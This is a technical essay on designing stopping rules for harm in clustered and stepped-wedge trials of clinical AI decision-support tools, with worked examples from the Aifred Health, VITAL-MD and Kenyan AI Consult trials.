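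Many analysts instead use a logistic model, in which each clinician's log-odds of a bad outcome are normally distributed around the average for the clinician's arm. The estimated effect then describes a typical clinician rather than the whole population. With the example trial's ICC, a typical clinician has a risk of about 1.8%, but the average patient's risk is 2% because a few clinicians have much higher risks. *Design of Bayesian Clinical Trials with Clustered Data* (2025) explains how to recover the population figure by averaging the posterior draws over the differences between clusters. This step is necessary when the harm threshold is stated as extra bad outcomes per 1,000 patients.

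The model also needs a prior for how much clinicians differ. With 100 clinicians, this prior has little effect, because the data show the variation well enough. With ten it can decide whether the trial stops. Suppose each clinician has so many patients that chance barely affects her average, and the difference between the arms is exactly two estimated standard errors towards harm. The probability of harm is then:

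| Assumption about variation between clinicians | 10 clinicians | 100 clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Prior flat on the logarithm of the standard deviation | 96.0% | 97.6% |
| Prior flat on the standard deviation | 94.8% | 97.5% |
| Prior flat on the variance | 93.3% | 97.5% |

With ten clinicians and a 95% threshold, the trial would stop under one of the three priors and continue under the other two, although an analyst could describe all three as uninformative. The FDA's guidance warns in general terms that when the data contain little information about a parameter, a vague prior may give weight to values known to be unlikely and strongly affect the estimates. A prior flat on the variance gives most of its weight to enormous differences between clinicians, which makes any difference between the arms look more like chance.

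The prior that is flat on the logarithm works in this simplified case, but it fails when patients' outcomes also vary by chance. It then puts unlimited weight on between-cluster variation close to zero, and the posterior is no longer a valid distribution.

A prior that reflects plausible values would be better. In the logistic model, for instance, the standard deviation between clinicians could have a half-normal prior (the positive half of a normal distribution) with a scale of 0.5, which puts 95% of the weight below about 1. If the standard deviation were 1, a clinician one standard deviation above the typical one would have 2.7 times the odds of a bad outcome, which is already a very large difference. With few clusters, the investigators should also show how the decision would change under a wider and a narrower prior.

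### Two designs for a depression tool

Shen compared two ways of enrolling physicians for a trial of a depression tool made by Aifred Health, a Canadian company. The software uses a patient's characteristics and medical history to predict how well each treatment would work. Shen developed the two designs with Shirin Golchi, Erica Moodie and David Benrimoh, and they published them in 2022. Benrimoh was a director, shareholder and employee of Aifred Health.

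After an interim analysis, one design adds more physicians, and the other adds more patients of the same physicians. With a maximum of four physicians per arm and six patients per physician, an analysis halfway through includes two physicians per arm with six patients each in the first design, and four physicians per arm with three patients each in the second.

Both designs use the same decision rule. Let θ be the improvement due to the tool, δ the smallest improvement that matters and U the threshold. The trial stops for benefit if

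P(θ > δ, given all data so far) > U

The simulations set δ to zero and U to 0.95 or 0.98. For symptom scores, the average in each arm had a normal prior with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1,000, which is practically flat. Yes-or-no outcomes such as remission used the binomial and beta model above, with a uniform prior on each arm's average. The ICC had no prior. The analyst fixes or estimates it and then treats it as known, which makes the probabilities slightly too extreme. The effect is small with 20 physicians per arm, where a 98% threshold at a single look would produce false positives in about 2.3% of trials instead of 2%.

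Shen simulated 3,000 trials for each combination of settings, with up to three interim looks and ICCs from 0.05 to 0.15. For symptom scores, a threshold of 0.95 gave false positive rates well above 5% in both designs. Extra looks raised the rates further, while the ICC had little effect. Group sequential theory also predicts rates above 5% at this threshold. With one interim look, eight patients per physician and an ICC of 0.1, a z threshold of 1.645 should give a false positive rate of about 8.0% when the trial adds physicians and 7.5% when it adds patients. A threshold of 0.98 should lower these to about 3.4% and 3.1%.

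For yes-or-no outcomes, Shen found that false positive rates in the design that adds patients fluctuated around 5% even with a threshold of 0.95, and considered that threshold acceptable. The same theory predicts a rate of 7.5% or slightly more, so a new trial shouldn't rely on this result without its own simulations.

Power depended mainly on the number of physicians and the ICC. Suppose the tool improves symptoms by 0.3 standard deviations, measured among patients of the same physician, the ICC is 0.05, each physician has eight patients and the threshold is 0.98. By the normal approximation, the final analysis alone would detect the improvement in about 58% of trials with 20 physicians per arm, 87% with 40 and 97% with 60. If the ICC is 0.15 instead, the figure for 20 physicians per arm falls to 37%. Doubling the patients per physician to 16 made little difference in Shen's simulations,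 so the team suggested keeping clusters small to spare physicians the work of finding suitable patients.

The posterior from one look can serve as the prior for the next only if new physicians join at each stage. When the same physicians continue, the analyst has to reanalyse all the data together, for the same reason that weekly e-values cannot be multiplied.

Neither design can stop for harm, although the team presents randomised trials as a way to establish such a tool's safety as well as its effectiveness. A harm rule would be easy to add:

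stop or pause if P(θ < 0, given all data so far) > H

where H can be lower than U. Suppose H is 0.95, there are 20 physicians per arm, the ICC is 0.05 and the tool worsens symptoms by 0.3 standard deviations. At a single interim look halfway through recruitment, the trial would detect the harm about 53% of the time if all physicians start together and 48% if they join in two groups. The harm rule would have false alarms in about 8% of trials of a tool with no effect.

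### Do Bayesian rules need adjusting for repeated looks?

Statisticians disagree about whether a Bayesian threshold should become stricter when the committee plans more analyses. Zhou and Ji show that if the threshold stays at 95% and the prior is weak, a treatment with no effect is declared beneficial in 5% of trials with one analysis, 8% with two, 13% with five and 39% with 1,000. Those who want an adjustment consider this decisive, because a regulator applies the same rule to many products and needs to know how often it will approve useless ones.

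Opponents reply that the number of planned looks does not change what the data show. In an example Zhou and Ji take from the statistician Donald Berry, two investigators have the same 200 outcomes and the same z of 1.75. One had planned to enrol another 200 patients if z was below 1.88, so she cannot yet claim a benefit. The other can claim one because he had planned to stop at 200, with a threshold of 1.645. It seems odd that their intentions should change the conclusion, and in a Bayesian analysis they do not, because the posterior depends only on the prior and the data, provided that the decision to stop was based on those data.

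Opponents also object to the type I error rate itself, because it is calculated by assuming that the treatment has no effect, which nobody knows to be true. They think a regulator should care about the chance that an approved treatment doesn't work. A researcher also can't reach a desired conclusion simply by looking at the data until it appears, because if the probability of benefit is 94% today, its expected value after the next patient is also 94%.

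This last argument is correct only on average over the prior. If the prior matches the true spread of effects across trials, at most 5% of the trials that stop at a 95% threshold reach the wrong conclusion, however often the committee looks at the data. In one set of simulations by Zhou and Ji, true effects were small, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but the analyst's prior had a standard deviation of 10. The share of positive findings that were wrong rose from 0.9% with one analysis to 5.2% with ten and 22.5% with 1,000. When the prior had the correct standard deviation, the share stayed at about 5% or lower.

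The same thing happens to a harm rule in the example trial. Suppose the effects of decision-support tools in general follow the sceptical prior. If a result at the first look just reaches a 95% probability of harm under the flat prior, the true probability is about 82%. For a result that just reaches 95% at the final analysis, it is 92%. The flat prior overstates the probability of harm most at the earliest looks, because it gives enormous effects the same weight as small ones.

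People who accept that the evidence doesn't depend on the stopping plan may still want the decision to depend on it. Zhou and Ji give an example with explicit losses for wrong conclusions and for enrolling patients. Two investigators again have the same 200 outcomes and a z of 1.75, and both could enrol up to 400 patients. The best decision is to stop if no further interim look is planned, but to continue if one is planned after 300 patients. The planned look makes continuing more attractive because it offers another chance to stop before enrolling all 400.

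Zhou and Ji consider the purely Bayesian approach ideal in principle, but recommend checking its error rates and adjusting the threshold where necessary. They prefer this to adjusting the prior, which would change the estimated effect as well as the decision. Their advice seems sensible, though in the example trial the sceptical prior with an unadjusted 95% threshold already gives almost the same harm boundary as a rule that spreads a 5% false-alarm probability across the trial's analyses. An unadjusted threshold with a flat prior is much harder to defend as a statement of belief, but a committee might still accept its false alarms to find harm sooner.

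### Calibrating the thresholds

Investigators calibrate a Bayesian rule by choosing thresholds so that its error rates meet a target. In the Pfizer-BioNTech trial of a Covid-19 vaccine, which had a Bayesian design with four planned interim analyses, the boundaries kept the overall chance of a false finding of benefit at 2.5%. In the example trial, with a flat prior, raising the constant threshold for harm from 95% to about 98% would reduce the false-alarm rate from 12.5% to 5%.

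Even when a trial's overall false positive rate is fixed, the stopping rule determines how much of that error can occur at early looks. *From aggressive to conservative early stopping in Bayesian group sequential designs* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026) redesigned HYPRESS, a German trial of hydrocortisone for severe sepsis. With two interim looks, a constant threshold of 98.9% kept the overall false positive rate at 2.5%. But the chance of a false positive at the first look was 1.03%, compared with 0.13% under the Haybittle–Peto rule and 0.01% under an O'Brien–Fleming-type rule. A constant Bayesian threshold behaves almost exactly like Pocock's boundary.

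To remedy this, He and colleagues propose a stricter threshold in the first half of the trial and a laxer one in the second. With four interim looks and 368 patients, a constant threshold of 99.2% gave 80.1% power. Using 99.82% early and 98.8% later raised the power to 83.4% with the same overall error, although an effective treatment then needed 256 patients on average instead of 242. They also propose predictive rules for the interim looks, and report that these also increase power and are conservative early on. Given the calculation above for a 90% rule, this must depend on a high enough predictive threshold.

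Aggressive early stopping, as He and colleagues call it, is a fault in a benefit rule but can be an advantage in a harm rule. A trial could therefore use their two-phase thresholds for benefit and a constant threshold for harm.

For cluster trials, investigators usually have to calibrate the stopping threshold by simulation. They generate thousands of trials with assumed values for the ICC, the baseline risk and the effect, apply the rule to each and count the errors. *Design of Bayesian Clinical Trials with Clustered Data* discusses ways to reduce the computing this takes, and *Designing and evaluating advanced adaptive randomised clinical trials* (Granholm, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) is a practical guide to adaptive designs. The simulations should include ICCs higher than the expected one, because a threshold calibrated with too low an ICC won't achieve the intended error rate if the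 analysis also uses that value.

Investigators can also average the power over a prior instead of assuming a single effect; this average is called assurance. *Bayesian design and analysis of two-arm cluster randomized trials using assurance* (2023) uses it to choose the sample size of a cluster trial. The example trial has 89% power if the tool halves the risk, but its assurance under the enthusiastic prior is about 70%, because even that prior includes smaller effects.

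Under the FDA's January 2026 guidance, investigators may set a threshold by calibrating it to a one-sided type I error rate, typically 2.5%, by interpreting the posterior directly if the prior accurately summarises existing evidence, or by weighing benefits against risks. A trial with interim looks needs criteria for each look. The guidance also allows a sceptical prior to replace stricter early thresholds, and an enthusiastic prior to limit early stopping for futility. It notes that results are more sensitive to the prior at an early look, when there are few data.

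The FDA's guidance on Bayesian methods was still a draft in June 2026, when the trade newsletter Clinical Leader covered it in *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods*. Even a final version would not be binding, and the guidance covers drugs and biological products rather than software. Investigators testing a decision-support tool can use its reasoning, but it doesn't establish what a regulator of such tools would accept.

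### When a lax rule for "no difference" is safe

A hospital that tests many low-risk changes, such as new wording for appointment letters, could reasonably choose quite different thresholds. It might require strong evidence of benefit, say a 99% probability, before paying to adopt a change everywhere. But it could drop a change and move on to the next idea once there was a 75% probability that the change made no important difference, because if it stopped wrongly it would miss only a small improvement.

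The same rule could be dangerous for a tool that influences prescriptions. Suppose the investigators in the example trial define "no important difference" as a change in risk of less than one percentage point in either direction. At the second look, 38 patients in the tool arm and 30 in the control arm have had a bad outcome. With a flat prior, the probability of no important difference is 78%, so the investigators would stop the trial and report that the tool is equivalent to usual care. But the same posterior gives an 82% probability that the tool raises the risk. Both figures are correct because most of the plausible harms are smaller than one point. But when the risk without the tool is only 2%, a rise of just under one point increases bad outcomes by almost half. An equivalence rule for a clinical tool would need a much narrower margin for harm, and the trial would then rarely have enough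 information to stop early for equivalence.

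## Rollouts in which every clinic eventually gets the tool

In the trials described so far, half the clinicians work without the tool until the end. A health system that has already decided to introduce a tool may prefer a stepped-wedge rollout, in which all clusters start without the tool and switch to it at randomly assigned times. To run the example trial this way, the investigators would randomly divide the 100 clinicians into four groups of 25 and split the trial into five periods, with each clinician seeing 18 patients per period.

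| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | tool | tool | tool | tool |
| B | – | – | tool | tool | tool |
| C | – | – | – | tool | tool |
| D | – | – | – | – | tool |

Each cell stands for 450 patients, so the clinicians treat 4,500 patients with the tool and 4,500 without it, as before.

Health systems often choose this design because they can't train everyone at once. Another common reason, according to *Optimal allocation of clusters in stepped wedge designs*, is a strong belief that the treatment works and that withholding it would be unethical. *The batched stepped wedge design* adds that the design suits changes that can't be undone, such as teaching. Software is easier to introduce and withdraw, although staff may still need training.

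Belief that the tool is beneficial is a weak reason to choose a stepped-wedge trial. *Five questions to consider before conducting a stepped wedge trial* points out that if the main purpose is to measure the effect, and nobody doubts the benefit, there is no ethical justification for making some clusters wait. If a phased introduction is inevitable, randomising the order gives better evidence than most non-randomised evaluations. Trials also often fail to show the expected benefit. Grayling and colleagues, in their 2017 paper on stopping rules for stepped-wedge trials, cite a review in which 31% of completed trials found no significant effect on any primary outcome.

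Such a rollout also has a statistical advantage when clusters differ a lot from one another, because each cluster serves as its own control. In the example trial the clusters differ little (the ICC is 0.0056), and the rollout provides only about 65% of the information of the original design from the same 9,000 patients. Its power to detect a halving of the risk is about 73% instead of 89%, and its power to detect a rise from 2% to 3% is about 52% instead of 70%. If the ICC were 0.05, the rollout would provide almost twice as much information as the original design.

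### Separating the tool from the calendar

Suppose the tool has no effect, but a seasonal illness raises everyone's risk from 2% to 3% in periods 4 and 5. Those two periods contain seven of the ten cells with the tool but only one of the ten without it. An analyst who simply compared patients treated with and without the tool would find risks of 2.7% and 2.1%, or about 122 bad outcomes against 95, and might conclude that the tool is harmful. If the risk fell over time instead, the same comparison could hide a real harm. The protocol *Design, rationale and analysis plan for the Stand Up for Health trial* calls time "a confounder by design" in stepped-wedge trials.

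The standard solution is a model that Hussey and Hughes published in 2007. For patient k of cluster i in period j,

outcome = μ + π_j + τ × X_ij + c_i + ε_ijk

Here μ is the average outcome in the first period, and π_j is how much period j differs from it in all clusters. X_ij is 1 if cluster i has the tool in period j and 0 otherwise, so τ is the effect of the tool. The term c_i is how much cluster i differs from the average cluster, and ε_ijk is the remaining variation between patients.

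In period 3, groups A and B have the tool while C and D do not. The season affects all four groups, so it can't explain a difference between them. Groups A and B might have had worse outcomes from the start, but period 1, when nobody had the tool, shows whether they did. The model combines all such comparisons. Periods 1 and 5 don't compare clinicians with and without the tool, so they only show how the groups differ when everyone works the same way.

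This separation depends on the assumption that time affects every cluster equally. If an outbreak reaches only group A's neighbourhood in period 2, the model will attribute part of its effect to the tool. The model also assumes that the tool has the same effect in its first week as in its last.

### Stopping early for benefit or futility

Grayling and colleagues combined this model with error spending. The information depends on which clusters have had the tool, and for how long:

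information after period t = [(σ² + t × σc²)(C × U − W) + σc² × (U² − C × V)] / [C × σ² × (σ² + t × σc²)]

C is the number of clusters, σc² is the variance of c_i, and σ² is the variance of ε_ijk divided by the number of patients per cluster per period. U is the number of cells with the tool so far. V is the sum of the squares of each cluster's number of periods with the tool, and W is the sum of the squares of the number of clusters with the tool in each period. For four clusters after period 3 of the grid above, U is 3, V is 2² + 1² = 5, and W is 1² + 2² = 5.

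They tested two scenarios. The first was based on a completed trial of communication skills training for doctors in four hospitals. It had five periods, with one hospital switching to the training at a time, and had 28% of its final information after period 2, 59% after period 3 and 86% after period 4. The second used 20 clusters and nine periods, the median values among completed stepped-wedge trials, and had 11% of its final information after period 2 and 59% after period 5. The next table shows how interim looks affect the number of patients.

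| Scenario | Looks after periods | Average if no effect | Average if the treatment works as hoped | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hospitals | 5 only | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 4 hospitals | 3, 5 | 1,149 | 1,184 | 1,800 |
| 4 hospitals | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1,043 | 1,113 | 2,080 |
| 20 clusters | 9 only | 1,260 | 1,260 | 1,260 |
| 20 clusters | 5, 9 | 965 | 1,042 | 1,620 |
| 20 clusters | 2, 4, 7, 9 | 878 | 1,064 | 1,980 |

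With the most looks, the average falls by 16% to 30%, but the maximum rises by about half. An O'Brien–Fleming boundary adds only 2% to the maximum in an ordinary trial. The increase is much larger here mainly because the rules in the table spend about half of the permitted error at the first look in the four-hospital scenario. When Grayling and colleagues spent the error more slowly in that scenario, the maximum fell to 1,680, and the average fell further, to 947 with no effect (a saving of 32%) and 1,040 with the hoped-for effect (a saving of 26%).

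Grayling, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Design optimisation and post-trial analysis in group sequential stepped-wedge cluster randomised trials*, went further and used a computer to choose both the boundaries and the switching times. One resulting design for the four hospitals gives one hospital the treatment from the first day. It needs 979 patients on average if the treatment has no effect, and never more than 1,400. One of the optimised designs for 20 clusters leaves one cluster without the treatment throughout, which improves the comparison but breaks the promise that every cluster will get it.

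All these figures assume known variances. When Grayling and colleagues simulated the four-hospital trial with variances estimated from the data, its false positive rate exceeded the intended 5%. With looks after periods 2 to 5, the rate reached 8.1% under ordinary maximum likelihood, but at most 6.5% under restricted maximum likelihood. With a single final analysis, the two methods gave about 6% and 5.4%, so part of the excess comes from having only four hospitals.

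Neither paper has a separate boundary for harm. The trial stops if the evidence of benefit is strong enough or weak enough, and a harmful treatment counts as one with weak evidence of benefit. In the four-hospital scenario with four looks, the lower boundary after period 2 is a z of about 0.2 in the direction of benefit. A trial of a harmful treatment would probably stop there, but so would almost 60% of trials of treatments with no effect, and the committee would not know whether the treatment was harmful or just ineffective.

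A rollout needs a rule for stopping if the tool causes harm, and arguably needs it more than an ordinary trial does, because the tool will reach every clinic. Grayling and colleagues note that when a rollout belongs to a larger programme, there may be no wish to stop it for futility, and they think a design with early stopping would then probably be inappropriate. But a programme that goes ahead regardless of futility still needs a rule for harm.

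### What the looks show about harm

Suppose the tool raises the risk from 2% to 3% in the example rollout, and the committee uses the lax harm boundary of 1.645. The table shows what the committee can expect to see after each period.

| Look after period | Patients treated with the tool so far | Share of final information | Expected z towards harm | Chance that z exceeds 1.645 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
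| 2 | 450 | 32% | 1.1 | 30% |
| 3 | 1,350 | 71% | 1.7 | 52% |
| 4 | 2,700 | 99% | 2.0 | 64% |
| 5 | 4,500 | 100% | 2.0 | 64% |

After period 2, only group A has used the tool, and the harm amounts to four or five extra bad outcomes. The trial has enrolled 3,600 patients by then, but seven-eighths of them received care without the tool. In the original example trial, an interim analysis after 3,000 patients has a 49% chance of crossing the same boundary.

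In the last period, clinicians treat another 1,800 patients with the tool, 40% of the total, but the trial gains only 1% more information because no clinicians are left without the tool for comparison. If the tool is harmful, about 18 of these patients have a bad outcome because of it. The committee should therefore treat the interim analysis after period 4 as the final analysis for harm and finish it before group D switches. The last period adds more information when clusters are large and differ more, as in Grayling and colleagues' four-hospital scenario, where it adds 14% of the information.

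A rule based on predictive probability automatically accounts for the remaining schedule. *Robust And Adaptive Design Approaches For Stepped Wedge Cluster Randomized Trials* (Wang, 2019) proposes a Bayesian design for rollouts in which each period brings new patients. The trial stops if, based on the predictive probability, the treatment looks effective or ineffective enough.

Under the flat-prior shortcut from the previous section, the final z has only an 8% chance of exceeding 1.96 if z is 1.8 towards harm after period 4 of the example rollout, and a 92% chance if it is 2.1. Either way, the committee has little reason to wait for period 5. But Wang's "ineffective" covers both harmless and harmful treatments, so a safety rule would also need the probability of harm.

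### What it means to halt a rollout

In an ordinary trial, the committee mainly decides whether to continue. In a rollout, it also has to decide what happens to clinicians who already have the tool and those still waiting. It could freeze the rollout, so that groups A and B keep the tool but nobody else gets it. It could also ask the investigators to turn the tool off everywhere, or only for some clinicians chosen at random.

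The next table compares these options for a committee that acts after period 3 of the example rollout. In every case the investigators keep measuring outcomes until the end of period 5.

| Decision after period 3 | Further patients treated with the tool | Final information compared with the original plan |
|---|---|---|
| Continue as planned | 3,150 | 100% |
| Freeze further switches | 1,800 | 134% |
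| Switch the tool off for half of groups A and B, and freeze | 900 | 123% |
| Switch the tool off everywhere | 0 | 72% |

Freezing the rollout exposes fewer patients than continuing and gives the committee more information, because half of the clinicians remain without the tool as a comparison group. Switching the tool off for a random half of its users exposes even fewer patients and loses little information. If the committee is unsure whether the tool is harmful, either choice is clearly better than letting group C get the tool on schedule. If it already has strong evidence of harm, it should switch the tool off everywhere, since the extra precision would not justify exposing another 900 patients.

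These results depend on the ICC and cluster size. In the four-hospital scenario, freezing after period 3 would leave 88% of the planned information, and switching the treatment off in both hospitals would leave 79%. Switching it off in only one would leave from 79% to 127%, depending on which one is randomly selected.

The clinicians who lose the tool have to be chosen at random. Some of those with the worst results will have had bad luck, and their results would improve even if they kept the tool. If a committee withdrew it from the worst performers, that improvement would look like proof that the tool had been causing harm.

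Unlike freezing, switching the tool off also breaks the usual stepped-wedge rule that clusters never go back to control. The information figures assume that a clinician who loses the tool immediately works as she did before. If she keeps a bad habit she learned from it, the model counts her later patients as untreated and underestimates the harm. The analyst could leave out her first weeks without the tool or estimate a separate effect for former users, but either would lose information.

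A halt can also disappoint clinics that joined because they expected to get the tool. Grayling and colleagues advise telling clusters beforehand that they may never receive it if the trial stops early. In *Response adaptive intervention allocation in stepped‐wedge cluster randomized trials*, Grayling, Wason and Villar (2022) question whether investigators should promise the treatment to every cluster. Their design changes the rollout during the trial in response to the results and lets investigators choose how to weigh statistical power against the benefit to patients. Writing such a plan in advance would spare the committee from improvising a halt under pressure.

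### A cardiac-arrest warning system in four hospitals

VITAL-MD, a recent South Korean trial, used the same grid as the four-hospital scenario. Its protocol, *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), describes DeepCARS, software that uses four routine vital signs to predict cardiac arrest within 24 hours. Several of its authors work for VUNO, which makes DeepCARS. One hospital switched to the software every 2.4 months over a year. The investigators expected about 73,000 admissions, including 7,000 patients whose score would exceed the alert threshold. They assumed that 6.7% of these high-risk patients would have a cardiac arrest without the software, and hoped to reduce this by 40%.

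The protocol includes three interim looks, when the second, third and fourth hospitals switch. At each look, the safety board compares the rate of cardiac arrests per 1,000 admissions with the rate in the same months of earlier years. If the rate is more than 50% higher, the board reviews the data in a closed session and may discuss changing or ending the trial. Doctors who suspect harm in an individual case can also contact the head of the board at any time. But Kim and colleagues set no criteria for switching the software off, because they consider it a passive tool with minimal risk.

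That reasoning is not entirely convincing. Clinicians can ignore the alerts, but DeepCARS replaces the older warning scores on the ward's screens. If it misses a patient whom the older scores would have flagged, that patient could get help later.

The 50% rule can miss large harms, especially early. If the board pools all four hospitals and looks at the latest period, the software would have to triple the arrest rate in the first hospital to trigger a review at the first look. It would have to double the rate in two hospitals at the second look, and raise it by two-thirds in three hospitals at the third. The rule is more sensitive if the board calculates the rate separately for each hospital with the software. Based on the planning figures, each hospital would have about 23 arrests among high-risk patients per period, and 36 would trigger a review. A hospital would reach that number about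 1% of the time by chance alone, and about half the time if the true rate rose by 50%.

In either case, the comparison is with earlier years, although the design is mainly meant to separate the software's effect from changes over time. South Korean hospitals had recently gone through a severe staff shortage. If the shortage raised the arrest rate in the earlier years, a harmful tool could look acceptable by comparison.

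The board could also apply a harm boundary to the randomised comparison. Based on the planning figures, the three looks would have about 27%, 59% and 86% of the final information. If the software raised the risk among high-risk patients by half, z would exceed 1.645 at these looks about 43%, 70% and 84% of the time. These probabilities are optimistic because they treat the variation between hospitals as known.

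With only four hospitals, randomisation itself provides little evidence. At the first look, one hospital has switched, and each hospital had a one-in-four chance of going first. Even if that hospital has the worst results of the four, the p-value based on the random order alone can't be lower than 25%. The minimum falls to 8% at the second look, when there are 12 possible orders, and to 4% at the third, when there are 24. Any stronger evidence depends on the model's assumptions about how hospitals vary.

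Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they had to reduce the planned number of hospitals, and they use small-sample corrections. Such small trials are not unusual. The IMPACT Collaboratory's *IMPACT authors provide insights into methodology* (2024) summarises a review of 61 stepped-wedge trials with two to six clusters, whose investigators rarely explained the small number.

The timing of the looks also gives the board little chance to act. Each look coincides with a hospital's switch to the software. That hospital has had a month's notice, and the transition between periods lasts only seven days. Unless the data are ready almost immediately, the next hospital will have the software before the board can respond. After the third look, all four hospitals use the software for another 2.4 months, covering about 14,500 admissions, with no further look scheduled.

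A halt would have been technically easy because DeepCARS was already calculating hidden scores in hospitals that had not yet switched. All four hospitals completed the rollout by the end of March 2026, and Kim and colleagues expect the main results in 2027.

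## Which harms a stopping rule can detect

A harm boundary can detect harm only in the outcome that the investigators count. In the example trial, this is an unspecified "bad outcome" that occurs in 2% of patients. The investigators in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult had to define a bad outcome, and their results show how much the definition matters.

### The trial of AI Consult

Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics between 22 April and 16 July 2025. They had randomised 52 clinical officers to have the tool and 51 to work without it. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Research assistants who didn't know which clinicians had the tool phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit.

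The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Two physicians from a panel of six judged each reported event, and a third settled disagreements.

Among the 9,347 patients analysed, treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio for failure with the tool compared with no tool was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because failure was rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks, so the adjusted result suggests about 23% fewer failures with the tool, although the unadjusted counts show slightly more.

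There were 33 serious adverse events (27 hospital admissions and 6 deaths). Among the analysed patients, 14 with the tool and 17 without it died or were admitted to hospital. The adjusted odds ratio was again 0.77, but the interval ran from 0.30 to 1.94, so the data are compatible with a tool that nearly doubles the odds of these outcomes. Independent reviewers attributed none of the events to the tool.

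The investigators reported every serious event to the data monitoring committee within 48 hours. The committee also held scheduled safety reviews, the first after 1,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues set no formal stopping rule for efficacy because the tool advises clinicians and does not manage patients itself. They also acknowledge that the trial had no prespecified non-inferiority or safety framework. The committee could therefore recommend stopping the trial for harm, but it had no agreed threshold for doing so.

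The paper's abstract nevertheless calls the assistance safe, as does the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The paper's discussion fits the data better. It cautions against treating the lack of a difference as evidence that care with the tool is equally safe, because the trial was too small to detect rare severe events.

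### What the first safety review could have seen

At the trial's overall rates, the first 1,000 patients would have had about 20 treatment failures and three serious events. With 20 failures, crossing a lax harm boundary of z = 1.645 would take a split of at least 14 with the tool against 6 without it, which gives a z of about 1.8. The chance of crossing that boundary at the first review would have been about 26% if the tool had raised the risk of failure from 2% to 3%, and about 57% if it had doubled the risk to 4%. Clustering hardly matters this early, since each clinician had seen only about ten patients.

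The committee could have learned almost nothing from comparing the number of serious events in each arm. If all three had been in the tool arm, the usual formula would give a z of 1.73, and a boundary of 1.645 would stop the trial. But if each event is equally likely to fall in either arm, all three land in the tool arm one time in eight, far more often than the 5% that the boundary implies. With so few events, the committee needs exact probabilities instead of z-values, and at least five events, all in the tool arm, are needed to bring the exact probability below 5%. Even a tool that doubled the rate of death and hospital admission would have had only about a 7% chance of producing a split that uneven.

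An early review of this size is still worth holding because it can reveal a disastrous tool, a broken follow-up system or a technical fault. In this trial, a configuration error briefly gave some control clinicians access to AI Consult, which affected 45 visits before staff corrected it. The committee can also read the individual case records. But most harmful tools would also have raised no concerns at the first review.

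Missing outcomes complicate the comparison further. The investigators lost contact with 61 patients in the tool arm and 29 in the control arm. If clustering is ignored, chance would not easily produce a gap this large. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as differences between the clinics where the two groups of clinicians worked. If a third of the lost patients in both arms had failed treatment, the z for the crude counts at the end of the trial would rise from 0.4 to 0.9 in the direction of harm. That wouldn't change the conclusion here, but a committee that sees twice as many missing patients in one arm should find out why before it relies on a boundary.

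### Why rare events need so many patients

After the committee's first meeting, PATH, the non-profit that sponsored the trial, hired two independent academics, Jishnu Das and Sam Watson. They estimated from simulations that the trial would have to grow to more than 100,000 patients to show a reduction in serious adverse events as well. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, gives a figure of about 139,000 in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*.

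A simple calculation gives numbers of this size. With p₀ and p₁ for the risks without and with the tool, a trial with 80% power and a two-sided 5% test needs

patients per arm ≈ 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)² × design effect

The number of patients a trial needs to detect a given percentage reduction is roughly inversely proportional to the baseline risk. About 0.35% of patients had a serious event, roughly a sixth of the share with treatment failure, so detecting the same relative reduction in serious events requires about six times as many patients. Detecting a reduction of a quarter, from 0.35% to 0.26%, requires about 62,600 patients per arm, or 125,000 in all, before allowing for clustering.

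At the trial's pace of 800 patients a week, enrolling 125,000 would take three years. Penda sees about 400,000 patients a year, so with automatic follow-up it could in principle supply them in a few months. The number of clinicians is a harder limit. If clinicians' rates of serious events vary as much, relative to the average, as the example trial assumes for bad outcomes, the ICC for serious events is about 0.001. One clinician's patients, however many there are, then provide no more information than about 1,040 independent patients. Fifty clinicians per arm provide the equivalent of at most 52,000, which is less than the 62,600 required per arm, so extending the trial with the same hundred clinicians could not have reached the target. With 90 patients per clinician, the trial would need about 1,500 clinicians and 136,000 patients.

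Agweyu and colleagues say that, after discussion with the relevant stakeholders, they decided not to extend the trial because of the logistics and resources involved. According to the paper, the advisers' estimate dates from 25 July 2025, nine days after enrolment ended. The decision seems reasonable, because an extension of a few thousand patients would have cost money without showing whether the tool saves lives.

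These sample sizes are the ones needed to show a modest benefit. For a safety rule, trialists can look for larger effects and accept more false alarms. The next table gives the number of patients needed for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of each outcome at a single look with a boundary of 1.645. It assumes 100 clinicians who start together and differ proportionally as much as those in the example trial.

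| Outcome | Expected in the first 1,000 patients | Seen in the whole trial | Patients needed to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 0.6 | 6 | 67,000 |
| Death or hospital admission | 3 | 33 | 12,000 |
| Treatment failure | 20 | 196 | 2,000 |

By its end, the Kenyan trial had about a 74% chance of detecting a doubling of deaths and admissions combined, but only about a 35% chance of detecting a 50% increase. A statistical boundary for deaths alone would have been almost useless. For a rare outcome like death, it is sensible to review each case promptly, as this trial did, and to base the boundary on a more common outcome.

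### When the counts and the model disagree

On the z scale used for harm boundaries, the crude counts of treatment failure give 0.42 towards harm, assuming the planned design effect of 1.5, while the adjusted odds ratio gives 1.52 towards benefit. With a flat prior, the probability that the tool increases treatment failure is 66% from the crude counts and 6% from the adjusted model. The adjusted interval excludes an increase of more than 8% in the odds of failure, but the crude interval, widened for clustering, includes increases of up to about 50%.

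News reports can hide this disagreement. NPR describes a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. A reader would not guess from this that treatment failed in more patients with the tool than without it.

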